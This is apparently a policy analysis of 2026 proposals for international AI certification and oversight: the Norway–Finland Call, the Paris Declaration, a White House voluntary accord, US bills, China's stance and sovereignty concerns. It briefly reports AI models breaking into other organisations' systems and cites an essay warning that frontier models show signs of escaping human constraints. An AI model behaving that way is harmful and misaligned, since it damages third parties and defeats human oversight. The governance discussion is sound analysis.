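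Aviation offers some support for pooling. Regional organisations in Africa, Central America and the Pacific help their members supervise aviation, and ICAO has begun assessing how well they do it. ICAO stresses that states remain responsible for the tasks they delegate, and still need enough of their own staff to deal with the organisation and understand its findings. West and Central Africa's average score for monitoring licence holders rose from 34.5% to 48.5% in ten years. This shows that poorer regions can improve, though the figures don't separate the effects of audits, outside help and governments' own efforts.

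Cutting off chips could cause more resentment than refusing a certificate. Belfield concedes that critics could see his agreement as dividing the world into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not, a long-standing complaint about the nuclear treaty. He would also have the agency spread the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. That help might be the main reason for a country with little AI industry to join, so the agency's founders would need to fund it from the start.

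### Models that cross borders as software

AI certification would be harder to enforce at borders than aircraft certification. Authorities can ground an aircraft that lands in their country, but a model can cross a border as a file or serve foreign users from a data centre at home. Customs officers also can't tell whether a machine part was designed with an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. Blocking sales by a large, visible company is feasible, but tracing every product made with its model probably isn't.

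Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so once someone has published or stolen a model, many more people can use it than could have built it. Withdrawing the model's certificate won't remove those copies.

The main reply is to check the hardware during training. Belfield points out that the finished model is intangible, but training it requires expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. A register could record who owns each advanced chip. An inspector could send a chip a coded signal and time the response, which would take longer than expected if someone had moved the chip to a distant country. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft, would have governments report large concentrations of such hardware and accept checks for undeclared sites.

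Controls on training could also help with harms that occur before release, like the OpenAI and Anthropic attacks of 2026. Belfield's plan could eventually require regulators to approve large training runs in advance and test the models during training.

Hardware checks have two weaknesses. The first is that they may not cover military work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act and many other countries' frameworks exempt defence. A government could put a training run under its defence ministry and keep inspectors out, so the international body would at least need governments to declare which sites are military.

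The second weakness is that developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a dangerous model that costs €100 million to train today would cost €10 million in two years and €1 million in four. At first only a handful of companies could afford it, but soon thousands could. Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, removed the need for huge data centres.

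Lowering the inspection threshold would catch smaller training runs, but each reduction would also bring in many more companies and data centres. Hardware checks could therefore give a certifier a few years' warning of each new level of capability, and governments could use that time to prepare for its spread.

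## Who supports an international AI body in 2026, and what would it be allowed to do?

Governments took up the idea of an international AI institution in the autumn of 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. In September the leaders of Norway and Finland launched an appeal that raises the possibility of one, and in November nine governments signed a declaration in Paris on testing advanced models. Neither text sets up a certification body. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, have signed neither, and the US government is relying on voluntary promises from its companies.

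### The September Call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, made three requests in an appeal published on 21 September (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
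2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

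The leaders call the testing mandatory but address the request to companies, without naming an authority that would require it. "Enable verification" could mean inspecting data centres, checking national regulators as ICAO does, or only publishing test methods for others to use. The text does not mention certificates or penalties.

The first list had 22 signatories, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), reports 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission. The list remains open, so the total may have grown.

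The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but only eight of the EU's 27 members and no Latin American country. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed as of 22 September. Stanciuc also reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming presidency of the G20, so not signing did not always mean opposing the idea.

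The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the initiative, according to Emarat Al Youm's *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). On 23 November the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Call, but the main message her ministry took from it was much vaguer. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, that message was that AI should be human-centric and well governed, and that countries should share its benefits more evenly.

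### The Paris Declaration

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris meeting on 9 November. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) gives the first list of signatories, with six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's version, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed. Google and Meta did not, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the US did not sign.

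According to these early lists, every member of the ten-member international network of AI institutes except South Korea and the United States has backed one text or the other. But the Declaration does not repeat the Call's request for a new institution, so the UK, France and Japan have not committed themselves to one.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository that could hold test methods and results. They also see a role for the institutes' network in making results "more comparable and accessible".

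Even if results were comparable, a Japanese authority could read a British report in the agreed format and still repeat every test, because the Declaration does not commit countries to accept each other's findings or certificates. The standard format would still help, since the institutes' joint exercises showed how much a score depends on settings and effort, which readers can't see from the number alone. It would help least with the most dangerous capabilities, where governments will treat most findings as sensitive.

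Legal authority stays with each country. The signatories promise compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. Because a standard can be "recognized", a small country could adopt one written elsewhere instead of drafting its own.

The developers' promise on outside testing is weak. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, which leaves much of the decision to them. Their promise to build shutdown mechanisms is firmer because it applies to training and internal use. The attacks of 2026 happened before release, a stage that the EU's AI Act may not cover.

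On serious incidents, the signatories committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and saw value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements. They set no deadlines, and a new cooperation mechanism is only an idea to explore. The French safety group CeSIA said the Declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared risk limits. The missing limits are the bigger gap for certification, because certifiers would have no agreed thresholds to test models against.

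### Washington's voluntary accord

On 29 September, eight days after the Call, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan in which companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough power to act, bring in outside assessors, and have an independent board committee review progress. The White House announced no way to enforce the commitment. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said it was very hard to have outsiders "get into these models" because the models are so complex.

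The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on some. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement.

| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how it will put internal controls in place |
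| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors are due a month before the standards they would check against, and each company writes its own standards. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

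Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord does not define who may assess a developer, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from rules that favour accredited assessors. However, the PIP breast implant scandal supports her argument, since the manufacturer chose and paid the certifier it deceived.

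US commentators disagree about whether self-regulation is a sensible start or an evasion. Londono (2026) argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the accord is in many ways a positive step but leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, says that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks.

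### An industry authority and three bills

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to go further than the accord by creating a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. A single set of industry rules would replace differing company standards and give auditors a common basis for testing.

FINRA, which the planners use as their model, can examine, fine or expel brokerage firms. It has this power because US federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. Without such a law, an AI authority could expel a company, but the company could keep selling its models. FINRA mainly supervises firms' conduct, so a close copy would probably certify developers' safety procedures before it certified models.

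Congress is considering stronger proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model, which comes closest to a type certificate.
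- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Any of these would give foreign governments a federal regulator to deal with. CAISI, the American member of the institutes' network, currently works on voluntary standards, so its promise to recognise a British test result would not bind any American company. But Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

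Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). American auditors may therefore have a legal duty in one state before the country has decided what an audit should contain.

### What China says it wants

China has endorsed an international AI institution for longer than most of the Call's signatories. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported talks within the UN on creating one, but stressed respect for national sovereignty and opposed exclusive groups of countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing hoped to base in Shanghai. China presented it mainly as a way to share AI and coordinate rules, with particular attention to developing countries, and did not propose that it inspect Chinese developers.

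China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). An essay published the same month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, 2026).

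China, like the Call, says it wants a UN institution and help for poorer countries, and the Qiushi essay expresses some of the same fears as the Call. "Verification" is the most likely sticking point, because a government that puts sovereignty first can accept common standards far more easily than foreign inspectors. The same is true of the United States.

### Which powers each scheme would move

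| Scheme | Writing rules | Issuing certificates | Inspecting national authorities | Punishing non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September Call | Possibly a new international institution | Nobody | Possibly the institution, if "verification" extends to regulators | Nobody |
| Paris Declaration | Stays national, with shared technical standards | Nobody | Nobody | Stays national |
| Joint Commitment | Each company | Nobody, though outside auditors report | Nobody | Nobody |
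| Standards Authority | An industry body | Possibly the industry body | Nobody | The industry body, over its members, if it copies FINRA |
| Bills in Congress | A US regulator, to differing degrees | The US government, under the MONITOR Act | Nobody | The US government |
| China's proposals | Coordination among states | Nobody | Nobody | Stays national |

Only the Call leaves room for transferring power to a body above the state, and it asks governments only to explore such a transfer. The American schemes would move power between companies and Washington. In most of the schemes, the power to be shared or moved is rule-writing, as it was when European aviation authorities formed the JAA. No government has offered to let a foreign body decide whether its own companies' models may be sold.

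### The sovereignty arguments

Secrecy is the most concrete reason for holding back. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that set the accord's deadlines. At the December meeting, officials and companies discussed recent AI discoveries about cryptography, which they said posed no "immediate and widespread threat". An international team testing a model's hacking skills might come across an unpublished flaw in a widely used code, and its members could take that knowledge back to their own countries. That is a good reason to keep foreign examiners away from some results, but a weaker reason to refuse any international body, because the body could examine the national regulator's methods without testing the models. Other countries would then have to trust the regulator to report honestly on companies its government is proud of.

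Industrial competition also gives governments a reason to resist outside control. After the White House meeting, Nvidia's Jensen Huang tied AI to "the future prosperity of our nation", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei spoke of winning the race and winning it safely. If a government lets an outside body delay its companies' models by three months, it loses that time to a rival country whose companies carry on. A rule that bound both countries would remove most of this objection, but each would want proof that the other was complying, and that proof requires inspections that both are reluctant to accept.

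Countries without a leading developer worry about depending on American or Chinese companies. A safety test cannot resolve that worry, as the EU's dispute over cloud certificates showed. Some governments may hope that common international rules would be harder for any one country to change. Others may fear that a demanding certificate designed around American models would favor the companies already in the lead. Desai makes the related point that assessment leaves gaps across the market if it is too expensive for smaller developers.

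Sovereignty can also be a reason for a small state to support an international body. Kenya has no vote in Congress, in the Council of the EU or on OpenAI's board, so it would gain influence by joining an organisation in which it had even a minor say. The Call reflects this in its demand that oversight not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

It is harder to decide how much of a say each country should have, and the European aviation treaty never settled this. If each country had one vote, countries with no frontier developers could outvote the United States and China, which have most of them, and those two would probably stay away. Weighting votes by the size of each country's AI industry would give Kenya little reason to join.

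### Could an American private body become the world's certifier?

A private standard can spread across borders without any government's agreement. In 2006 five payment card companies, four of them American, founded a council to write security rules for card data. Shops around the world follow those rules because their contracts for accepting cards require them to.

The Standards Authority could spread in the same way. Its three planners sell models almost everywhere. If insurers, cloud platforms and large buyers began to ask for its certificate, a bank in Manila would find the certificate in its supplier's contract even if the Philippine government had never discussed it. Some regulators would then find it convenient to accept the certificate, since few could test a frontier model themselves. The Paris Declaration refers to standards that national authorities have "recognized", which would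 leave room for this.

Private American certificates for AI are already on sale. Desai describes one offered jointly by the AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and a certification company called AIUC. It combines the accountants' established examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of the firm's AI agents.

Meta and xAI are not among the plan's reported planners, and an authority that covered only three developers would leave out the ones most likely to need checking. Rivals who agree on when to release products could also face problems under competition law. Chinese developers would have little reason to submit their models to a body founded by their American competitors.

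Other governments would have several objections, the most serious being that the companies under examination would set the pass mark and pay the examiner. FINRA addresses that problem by having a federal agency supervise it. For Brazil or France, this would replace one objection with another, because they would be relying on rules that only Washington could veto.

They could also object that American companies might concentrate on cyberattacks and biological weapons and give less attention to discrimination, or to how a model behaves in Telugu or Kiswahili. A foreign regulator would also have no right to see the test records behind a certificate, so it could not tell a thorough examination from a quick one.

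The EU's AI Act also restricts certifiers from outside the EU, which can do a notified body's work only if the EU has an agreement with their country. But the Act does not require a certificate for general-purpose models, so an American certificate could still become the customary one for them.

The history of ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, suggests how such a dispute might develop. ICANN is a private non-profit organisation in California, and the US Commerce Department oversaw its central function until 2016. Other governments objected for years to the US's special role, and some wanted to move the work to a UN agency. The US gave up its oversight, but by then ICANN was too useful to replace, and it remained a private organisation in California.

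The internet needs a single directory of names, but several AI certifiers could operate side by side. Foreign governments would therefore have more bargaining power over a Standards Authority than they had over ICANN, especially if they used it before the certificate became customary. They could recognize the certificate only if the Authority gave seats to non-American members, published its standards, and let a national AI institute repeat a sample of the tests. These conditions would not need a treaty, and companies might accept them to avoid separate examinations in every large market.
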